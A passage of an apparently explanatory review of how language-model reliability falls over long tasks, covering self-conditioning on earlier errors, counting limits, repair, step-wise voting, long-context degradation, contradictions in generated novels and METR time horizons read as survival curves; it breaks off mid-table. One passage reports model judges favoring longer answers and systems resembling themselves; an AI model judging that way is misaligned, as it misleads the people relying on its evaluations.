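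Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy even in those large models, and more errors lowered it further. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training models to produce the likeliest continuation of a text. After many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

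Self-conditioning can only affect a run after the first mistake, because until then the history contains no mistakes. Suppose a model starts with a 1% error rate per step, and each mistake adds one percentage point to it. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is still 37%, as in LeCun's formula. But the expected number of mistakes over 100 steps is 1.7, compared with 1 if the error rate stayed constant, and over 300 steps it is about 19 instead of 3. Self-conditioning therefore does the most harm in long tasks that could otherwise tolerate a few errors.

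*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, this time in long written answers. Accuracy fell as the answer grew even when the share of earlier errors stayed fixed, so length itself lowered accuracy there too.

Length can affect some parts of a task more than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the count wrong, and errors in processing the current record stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. But the hazard rate for errors in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first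 half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise came from the task becoming harder, even though the test was designed to keep every step equally easy. In the second half of the run, the model was no worse than in the first at recognizing a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it missed codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run, and it mistook more new codes for old ones as the list of old codes grew.

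Serval then changed one of the model's counts to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps. By contrast, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, but had little or no effect on the addition.

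### What reasoning before answering changes

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

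Other remedies worked less well. Self-conditioning persisted when the researchers prompted Gemma 3 models to write out their steps. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results and used up the context window sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

Reasoning may not protect models as well on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that earlier wrong answers can lead models into mistakes on problems they had initially answered with confidence. A failed attempt at a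 hard problem may suggest a wrong approach that is difficult to set aside, while a model can easily redo a small addition from scratch.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues then searched for the most words that reasoning models could handle in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last two columns of the table show what those results would imply if the error rate were constant.

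| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied error per step | Implied steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% | 6,759 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% | 1,342 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% | 1,193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | 373 |

The lengths are approximate because each model made only 20 to 50 attempts. Newer models have since replaced all four. Adding a list of numbers is also unusually forgiving, because a model can add them in any order or in groups.

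In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make the calls in order and copy exact values from one to the next. A single wrong digit would make the result wrong. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.25% per call.

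Another 71 runs never produced an answer, although some were development runs that the researchers stopped. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the implied error rate is 0.8% per call. But a constant error rate fits these runs poorly. Nearly half of them, about 35, ended within the first 24 calls, whereas a constant rate would predict about 19. Several of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. Failures clustered at the start and at one particular place, as the front-loaded account's claim about running would predict.

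Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same words into the model's visible messages did not help, so the format mattered as well as the content. The Qwen3 models in the running-total test did well without their earlier reasoning, so there is no general rule about whether to keep or discard it.

### Counting identical items

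Models show a very different pattern when they count identical items. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Stanford engineers Dai and Fan asked models to count, without tools, how many times a letter appeared in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". They later extended the test to 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). They measured each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

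Most models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range one-tenth of the model's capacity (the length at which its accuracy was 50%), or about 5 items for a capacity of 50. If the error rate were constant, a model with that capacity would fall to 80% accuracy at 16 items and to 20% at 116. The hazard rate therefore started near zero and rose sharply, which fits neither a constant error rate nor the claim that risk is concentrated early in a run.

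In the first version of the study, Dai and Fan proposed that a model has a limited number of internal states for counting, like a person counting on their fingers. Once the model has used them up, it guesses, often choosing a round number. They reported that giving the model a reasoning or coding question at the same time increased counting errors more than irrelevant text of similar length did, and took this as evidence that other tasks draw on the same states.

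The later version supports a weaker claim. Dai and Fan repeated the test five times with several kinds of second task, and in each of two models only one kind lowered counting capacity further. They concluded that the drop could come from a shared resource or some other kind of interference. They also found that, in six open models, the early layers still carried a signal of the count's size after the answers became wrong, but the later layers no longer turned that signal into an exact answer.

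Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Dai and Fan explain that a note such as "40 so far" is of little use if the model can't tell which of the identical items was the fortieth. On other long tasks, where they could write down the running value, three of the models reached up to several times their counting capacity. Writing a new number after each record also helps explain why Qwen3-8B kept a perfect count of 400 ledger records.

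The limit matters less when an agent can write a short program to count. Dai and Fan found that counting capacity correlates with METR's time horizon after controlling for general capability, but they do not show that long tasks depend on that capacity.

### Repairing mistakes

Most of these tests penalize any mistake, even one that an agent could easily fix, but *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) let models attempt repairs. Ten models extended and reorganized a growing Python program through a chain of tasks. Automatic tests checked the code after each task, and a model whose code failed had one chance to fix it. GPT-5 got furthest along the chains and repaired the largest share of its failures. Across the ten models, however, progress along the chain was only partly correlated with repair ability, and some smaller models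 were good at repairs but didn't get especially far.

The rate of unrepaired errors limits the length of such a chain. Suppose one model fails 5% of tasks and repairs 80% of those failures, while another fails only 2% but repairs 20%. The first leaves 1% of tasks failed after repairs, so it completes 69 in a row half of the time. The second leaves 1.6% failed and completes only 43 in a row half of the time, despite making fewer mistakes.

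Repair also becomes less likely after the first attempt fails. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to ten attempts to fix programs they had written. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. Of the programs that never recovered, between 38% and 49% stayed the same for all ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not improve recovery, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on the hardest set of problems. The two-state model described earlier assumes the same chance of recovery at every step, which is too optimistic for programs like these.

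Recovery depended mostly on the task. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed. Retries therefore help mainly with occasional errors on problems the model can already solve.

### Voting at every step

Another way to remove occasional slips is to ask for each step several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

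The system used a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each answer. The model saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and gave the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers for each move until one had come up three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

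If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For three error rates, the table shows the number of steps at which half of runs would still be error-free under this formula.

| Error per answer | No voting | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
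|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps | 56 | 506 | 4,548 |
| 1% | 69 steps | 6,794 | 673,000 | 67 million |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 692,000 | 691 million | 690 billion |

At a 1% error rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes the reachable length 99 times longer. A lead of three takes about 3.1 answers per step on average, so roughly three times the computation makes the reachable length nearly 10,000 times longer. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 0.1%. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle. Success still falls exponentially with length, as the compounding account predicts, but too slowly to matter for most purposes.

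All this assumes that errors on the same step are independent and that the right answer is the most common one. In two test runs on 10,000 random positions, Meyerson and colleagues found no position where GPT-4.1 mini was wrong both times. But when Sinha and colleagues tried voting with a Gemma 3 model in the running-total test, it helped little, probably in part because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

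In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the assumption fails for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two rows of colored pieces by sliding and jumping them. Most moves were easy for OpenAI's o4-mini, but on a few it was wrong more than half of the time. Voting makes the model less accurate on such moves. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing it to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 2%, so one such move is enough to make almost every run fail.

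On two of o4-mini's hardest moves, its usual mistake was to drop one red piece from a long row of identical red pieces. This resembles the failures in the counting study. The hard moves differed from model to model, so a move that was hard for one model could often have been solved by another.

Pushkin and Abbé dealt with this by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, then voting among predictions that started from different positions. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle.

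| Pieces of each color | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

In a larger version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A history of correct moves can therefore improve accuracy, just as a history of errors can reduce it. Splitting a task into isolated steps removes both effects.

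### When the model must also plan

Because researchers supply the method in these puzzles and sums, they can attribute failures to execution. The tests don't measure whether a model can find a method, notice that a plan is failing or judge whether a result is good enough. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

An agent with tools may not need to work through every step itself. Pushkin and Abbé point to earlier work in which models that failed to write out every move of a puzzle could write a program that solved it. Such an agent can complete thousands of steps by making a few decisions well.

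Success can fall much faster when an agent has to choose its own actions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened agent tasks in four stages. When the agent acted in a physical or simulated environment, success fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7% for GPT-5 models. It fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had managed 432 additions in a single turn.

Voting is also harder to apply to such tasks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps for the million-step puzzle, and they counted two answers as the same vote only if the answers matched exactly. They did not establish how a system could find a good division into steps by itself.

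## How long contexts and long documents degrade in finished language models

Most long documents don't have one right answer at every step, as the sums and puzzles in the controlled tests did, so researchers usually measure whether a model can still find a fact in a long input, or how often it contradicts itself in a long output. When a model reads a long report and writes a one-line answer, compounding errors can't explain a wrong answer, because the model has almost no output of its own to build on. When it writes something long, its own text becomes a large part of its input, so it can both miss facts in that input and build on its own errors.

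### Why average loss can improve while answers get worse

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, usually falls as the model sees more of a document. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that perplexity fell steadily for three models as the visible text grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost every setting, doubling the context improved prediction for more than 40% of tokens and made it worse for fewer. Earlier pages probably help a little with many words, because they establish the subject and vocabulary.

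But low perplexity does not show that a model can use the whole document, as Xiong and colleagues' two versions of Llama 2 illustrated. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) also found that perplexity did not match most results on answering questions about long texts or summarizing them.

In *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the mismatch to a small share of tokens. In one test, a model read a long list of labeled numbers and had to give the number on a particular line. Most of its answer repeated the wording of the question, and only the number depended on the list. The table shows the two parts separately for the shortest and longest lists.

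| | Yi-6B, 2,000 tokens | Yi-6B, 28,000 tokens | CLEX-7B, 2,000 tokens | CLEX-7B, 28,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 48% | 82% | 24% |
| Perplexity on the number | 1.49 | 2.08 | 1.31 | 2.59 |
| Perplexity on the rest of the answer | 2.15 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 2.24 |

The average can therefore improve while accuracy falls. If 9% of the tokens in a text behaved like the number in the Yi-6B test, their decline would raise the average loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) by about 0.03. A 0.04 drop in loss on each of the remaining tokens would more than cancel that, so the average would improve even though accuracy had halved.

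Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues devised LongPPL, the measure that Qiao and colleagues used in their training runs. It selects the tokens for which a strong model gives a large value of

log P(token, given all earlier text) − log P(token, given only the nearest text)

A difference above 2 means that the distant text made the token at least seven times as probable. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens passed this threshold; Arbuzov and colleagues put the share at about 9%. LongPPL also leaves out tokens that remain hard to predict with the whole text. Across nine models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, compared with −0.11 for ordinary perplexity.

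Nine models is a small sample, and most of them were small and are now old. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found the measure unstable for documents with fewer than ten key tokens, and *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that it worked less well than ordinary perplexity on short chains of reasoning.

The 9% figure also supports the key-token model less than it seems to. Fang and colleagues dropped tokens that were hard to predict from the whole text, which left the places where a model has to recall something, such as a name or a date. A novelist's choice of murderer may be impossible to predict from the earlier chapters, so LongPPL would leave it out, even though the rest of the book depends on it.

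### Tests that lengthen only the input

Long documents often come with harder questions. To isolate the effect of length, *Context Rot* (2025) kept the question fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around the one sentence that answered it. The study was done by Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families.

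Performance fell as the input grew, most of all when the hidden sentence had little in common with the question. The stronger models did well on such cases when the input was short. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, which suggests that the amount of competing text mattered more than the distance to the answer.

The task was harder when the input also contained sentences that almost answered the question. One question asked for the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, and the added sentences were about advice from a professor or from a high school classmate. A single such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop tended to grow as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A wrong answer is likely to be worse for an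 agent, because the agent may base later steps on it instead of searching again.

Newer models have replaced the ones Chroma tested, and at least one handles an easy version of this problem very well. To check its automated judge, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* planted pairs of contradictory statements in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 of them in the right category. A weaker model's success rate fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. However, the planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test resembles Chroma's easiest questions more than its hard ones.

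Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) tested ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but used inputs of at most 128,000, leaving more than half of every window untested. According to Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench asks 36 questions about 30 stories and shortens each story to several lengths while keeping the important details. The shorter versions probably also contain fewer near misses, so a lower score on the full story may not be due to length alone.

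These tests matter for writing and agent work because every long run produces a long input. A model that uses long inputs less reliably will make more errors late in a run even when the history contains no errors, as the smaller models did in the running-total test. This goes against the front-loaded account's claim that risk falls as a run continues.

### Longer answers and weaker knowledge

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors compound in written answers. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and checked every factual statement against Wikipedia and web search results. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. If facts were equally dense throughout, the additional 400 words had almost twice the error rate of the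 100-word version.

A planted error did not spread, although this pattern looks like compounding. The researchers took the first sentence of each biography, falsified a detail such as the birth date, and had the model continue from there. Compared with continuations of the original opening, accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower in the next sentence and 0.4 points higher over everything after the first sentence. An error made the next statement slightly more likely to be wrong but had no significant effect beyond that.

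The length of the preceding text didn't explain the decline either. A 200-word section on the person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words on another part of their life or more than 400. Accuracy depended instead on how much the model had to write about one subject. It was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model wrote 200 words on each of two subjects than when it wrote 400 words on each separately. Zhao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o used its most reliable knowledge first and then filled the remaining space with less certain details.

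So an error rate can rise with length because the task gets harder, even if no error causes another. Access to a search engine might remove much of this effect. But the experiment covers one model and at most 500 words, and the facts in a biography depend little on one another, unlike events in a story, where later ones have to fit earlier ones. A wrong birth date, for example, rarely affects what the model should write about someone's career.

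### Where contradictions fall in a story

Li and colleagues recorded where contradictions appeared in their stories for seven types of error. On average, the contradicted fact appeared 14% to 24% of the way through the story. The contradicting passage appeared 12% of the way through for confusions of narrative viewpoint, 34% to 41% for most other types, and 49% for contradictory dates.

If contradictions were equally likely at every point, their average position would be 50% of the way through the story. If each passage had the same small chance of conflicting with every earlier one, the average would be about 67%, because later passages have more to conflict with. All seven averages are below 50%, so they are not evidence that the error rate rises through a story of this length. The rate might even fall, as the front-loaded account's running claim predicts, but the averages would also be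 low if the judge reported a few clear contradictions and missed later ones.

The judge missed many errors. It found 55% of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found only 17%, so human readers are not an easy solution.

In two Qwen models, the passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning that the models were less certain which word should come next. This is some evidence that much of the risk comes from a few decisions, but a difference this small would probably not reliably identify the passages likely to contain contradictions.

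### Error rates at the end of a novel

An automated judge misses more contradictions in a longer story. It reported only 2.5 times as many at 100,000 words as at 20,000. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* therefore has the judge report only the contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still checking that passage against everything earlier.

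Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the stories chapter by chapter from an outline. In one method, the model rewrote a summary of the story after each chapter and saw only the outline and that summary when writing the next. In the other, it kept structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and could search or reread earlier chapters. Each method was used for 100 stories at each length up to 50,000 words, and 50 at 100,000. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words in the final stretch and leaves out abandoned plot threads, which the judge counted over the whole story.

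| Writer and memory | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 8.5 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 5.8 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, notes | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The error rate rises between 10,000 and 20,000 words in all four rows. The method probably explains part of this increase, because the final stretch of the shortest stories is the whole story, including an opening that has little to contradict. From 20,000 to 100,000 words, the rate stays about the same when a summary is used and falls by about a fifth when notes are used, even though the earlier text grows many times longer.

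This is the best available evidence on error rate by position, and it mostly favors a constant rate. If earlier contradictions caused many new ones, the last chapters of a novel should be much worse than the end of a 20,000-word story, and they are not. The rate does fall with notes, but too little to support the claim that a model makes nearly all its mistakes early. The total number of contradictions still grows almost in proportion to length. This evidence is limited because the table compares the endings of different stories rather than successive parts of the same one.

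The absolute error rates are much less reliable than the trend. By Li and colleagues' measure, which counts the number of error types found, GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words when it wrote a whole story in one go, while their judge found 0.11 for the older GPT-5. Luna is unlikely to be almost 50 times less consistent, so most of the gap must come from the judges and their instructions. In a check on 20 stories, marking every chapter for inspection nearly tripled the number of errors the newer judge reported, without making its reports noticeably less accurate. GPT-5's very low rate is therefore a poor basis for estimating how long a story can remain free of contradictions.

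The newer judge also overreports contradictions. It reported 6 of 24 harmless pairs of planted statements as contradictions of the type under test, and it assigned each planted contradiction to about four types on average. These errors matter less when comparing lengths, provided they affect every length equally.

### Outlines, notes and revision

Structured notes helped most where the story depended on an exact earlier fact. Compared with a summary, they halved the rate of errors in characters' memories and appearance in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 100,000-word stories, and cut confusions over names by three quarters. A model can drop or alter a detail that seemed unimportant each time it rewrites a summary, but it can change one entry in structured notes without rewriting the rest.

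The team removed the notes and the ability to look back, one at a time, to see which mattered in DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories. The complete system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, counting abandoned plot threads. The rate was 9.4 without notes, 9.8 without lookback, and 10.9 with only a summary. Without notes, the model reread and searched earlier chapters much more often but still made more mistakes than with them.

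Planning ahead did not always reduce contradictions. For 10,000-word stories, using an outline and a summary cut GPT-5.6 Luna's contradiction rate from 8.0 to 6.7 compared with writing in one pass, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DOME, an older system that adjusts its outline as it writes and stores facts in a network of linked entries, did worse than one-pass writing with both models, though the team tested it on only 20 prompts. Li and colleagues found that most models contradicted themselves more often when the prompt gave only a minimal plot idea than when it supplied an outline, an opening, or a beginning and an ending.

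The models could correct earlier chapters but averaged at most 2.3 corrections per story, even at 100,000 words. The improvement therefore came mainly from avoiding contradictions while writing, and the experiment shows little about how well a full second draft would work.

With the notes in place, DeepSeek's cost stayed between 13 and 17 cents per 10,000 words at every story length. The notes grew from 34 recorded past events in its shortest stories to 158 in its longest, a 4.6-fold increase for stories about 9.5 times as long. The number of facts a writer must remember may grow more slowly than the text, but the system's design could also explain the pattern, because the model recorded about four events per chapter and the longest stories had only four times as many chapters.

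### Slips and commitments

A local slip is a mistake that harms nothing later, such as one sentence that gives a brown-eyed character blue eyes. An early commitment is a choice that constrains the rest of the text. If a character dies in chapter two but the plot needs her in chapter nine, the writer must either contradict the death or manage without her.

If the character returns without explanation, the judge can report a contradiction. If the model writes around her absence, the story stays consistent but may become much worse, without adding to the count of contradictions. A level rate of contradictions therefore rules out compounding contradictions, but not the kind of compounding in which a poor decision weakens everything built on it.

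Abandoned plot threads give some indication of how models handle commitments. With notes, GPT-5.6 Luna left about one thread unresolved in a 10,000-word story and about two in a 100,000-word one, so the number grew much more slowly than the text. But the judge had to examine the entire story to find these errors, and that is when it is most likely to miss some.

An outline makes many of the important commitments before the first chapter, while they are short and easy to revise. It can also lock in a bad decision. The summary and notes versions of each story used the same outline, which the models could not change while writing, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much damage a bad outline would do.

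Scores for overall quality should in principle reflect a weak plot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the stories average scores between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 at every length, with either kind of memory. But at a rate of six contradictions per 10,000 words, only about one 10,000-word story in 400 would have none if contradictions were independent. So nearly every story failed by the strict standard of LeCun's formula, despite the high average scores. Most of the contradictions may have been minor, but the scores are weak evidence that the plots held together.

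Model judges often disagree with people about long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same text as experts 53% of the time on pairs of creative texts averaging about 3,500 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Giving the judges a list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57% but did not raise DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) adds that model judges may favor longer answers, particular writing styles, and systems that resemble themselves. This last bias could affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, since it belongs to the same family as one of the two writers it scored.

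A low rate of contradictions can also hide poor writing. In Li and colleagues' results, LongWriter-Zero wrote more than 13,000 words per story with only 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words, about the same rate as Grok 4, whose stories averaged under 3,000 words. But LongWriter-Zero scored far below human writers in the POLARIS comparison because it repeated itself heavily. A repetitive story introduces few new facts that could contradict earlier ones.

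## Agent success rates by task length, read as survival curves

An agent that leaves a program broken has failed its task, whereas a novel can continue after a contradiction in one chapter. METR has tested many agents on tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours, and the share of tasks an agent completes falls as they get longer. Several analysts have treated this decline as a survival curve, a graph of how much of a group is still going after a given time. Read this way, the curve also gives the hazard rate per step, where a step is a minute of human work, however long the agent takes. A falling hazard rate would support the front-loaded account's claim about running.

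### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite behind most of the published analyses contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks have no usable measurement. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate.

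An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each run either passes or fails. METR fits this curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon (the length at which the success rate is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so it is S-shaped when length is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, so β was about 1.

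METR (2026) stresses that a two-hour horizon refers to the human labor an agent can replace, not to how long the agent can work alone. It adds that agents are usually much faster than people when they succeed.

What counts as one task also matters. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. An agent that solves half of such problems will solve about 500 of them, and no failure affects the rest. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that can only be understood by knowing the earlier ones.

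So the long tasks in the suite may contain harder decisions as well as more of them, a problem the controlled tests with sums and puzzles were designed to avoid. The suite's tasks are still tidier than most real work. METR rates them on sixteen kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8.

### A half-life for agents

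The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a simpler curve fits METR's early results about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The success rate is then

0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, so an agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

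A constant hazard fit the AI results only approximately. It puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, while METR measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The human results fit less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also noted that the human curve combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

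### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard rate change with time. The success rate is

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ is the scale and k the shape. With k equal to 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At a k of 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

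Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but the shape of their curves, which k measures, had changed little over the years. Progress had therefore come from changes in the scale parameter, and the gap in k between models and people remained.

This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for agents with the same 50% horizon. The last column uses METR's formula with β equal to 1.

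| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

On tasks ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant hazard almost never succeeds, while one with the human shape succeeds a fifth of the time. But a lower k makes success less likely on tasks shorter than the horizon. An agent with the human shape would fail about a quarter of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, compared with 7% under a constant hazard.

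The curves differ most at the high reliability that many jobs require. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the longest task it could complete 99% of the time would be about nine minutes under a constant hazard and 31 seconds with a k of 0.6. With a k of 0.37, it would be less than half a second, which suggests that the fitted curve doesn't hold so far from the data.

Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the fit, and concluded that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. METR estimates that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

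Estimates for a single model are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be closer to the human value. Its estimated k was instead similar to other agents', which Ord found puzzling and thought might be due to a lack of data. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

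### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The hazard in Hamilton's result can appear to fall simply because some tasks carry a higher risk of failure than others. METR's curve uses only the final result of each run, and its two-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, though it seems to.

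Suppose half the tasks of every length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour.

| Task length | Success on safer tasks | Success on riskier tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard over the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
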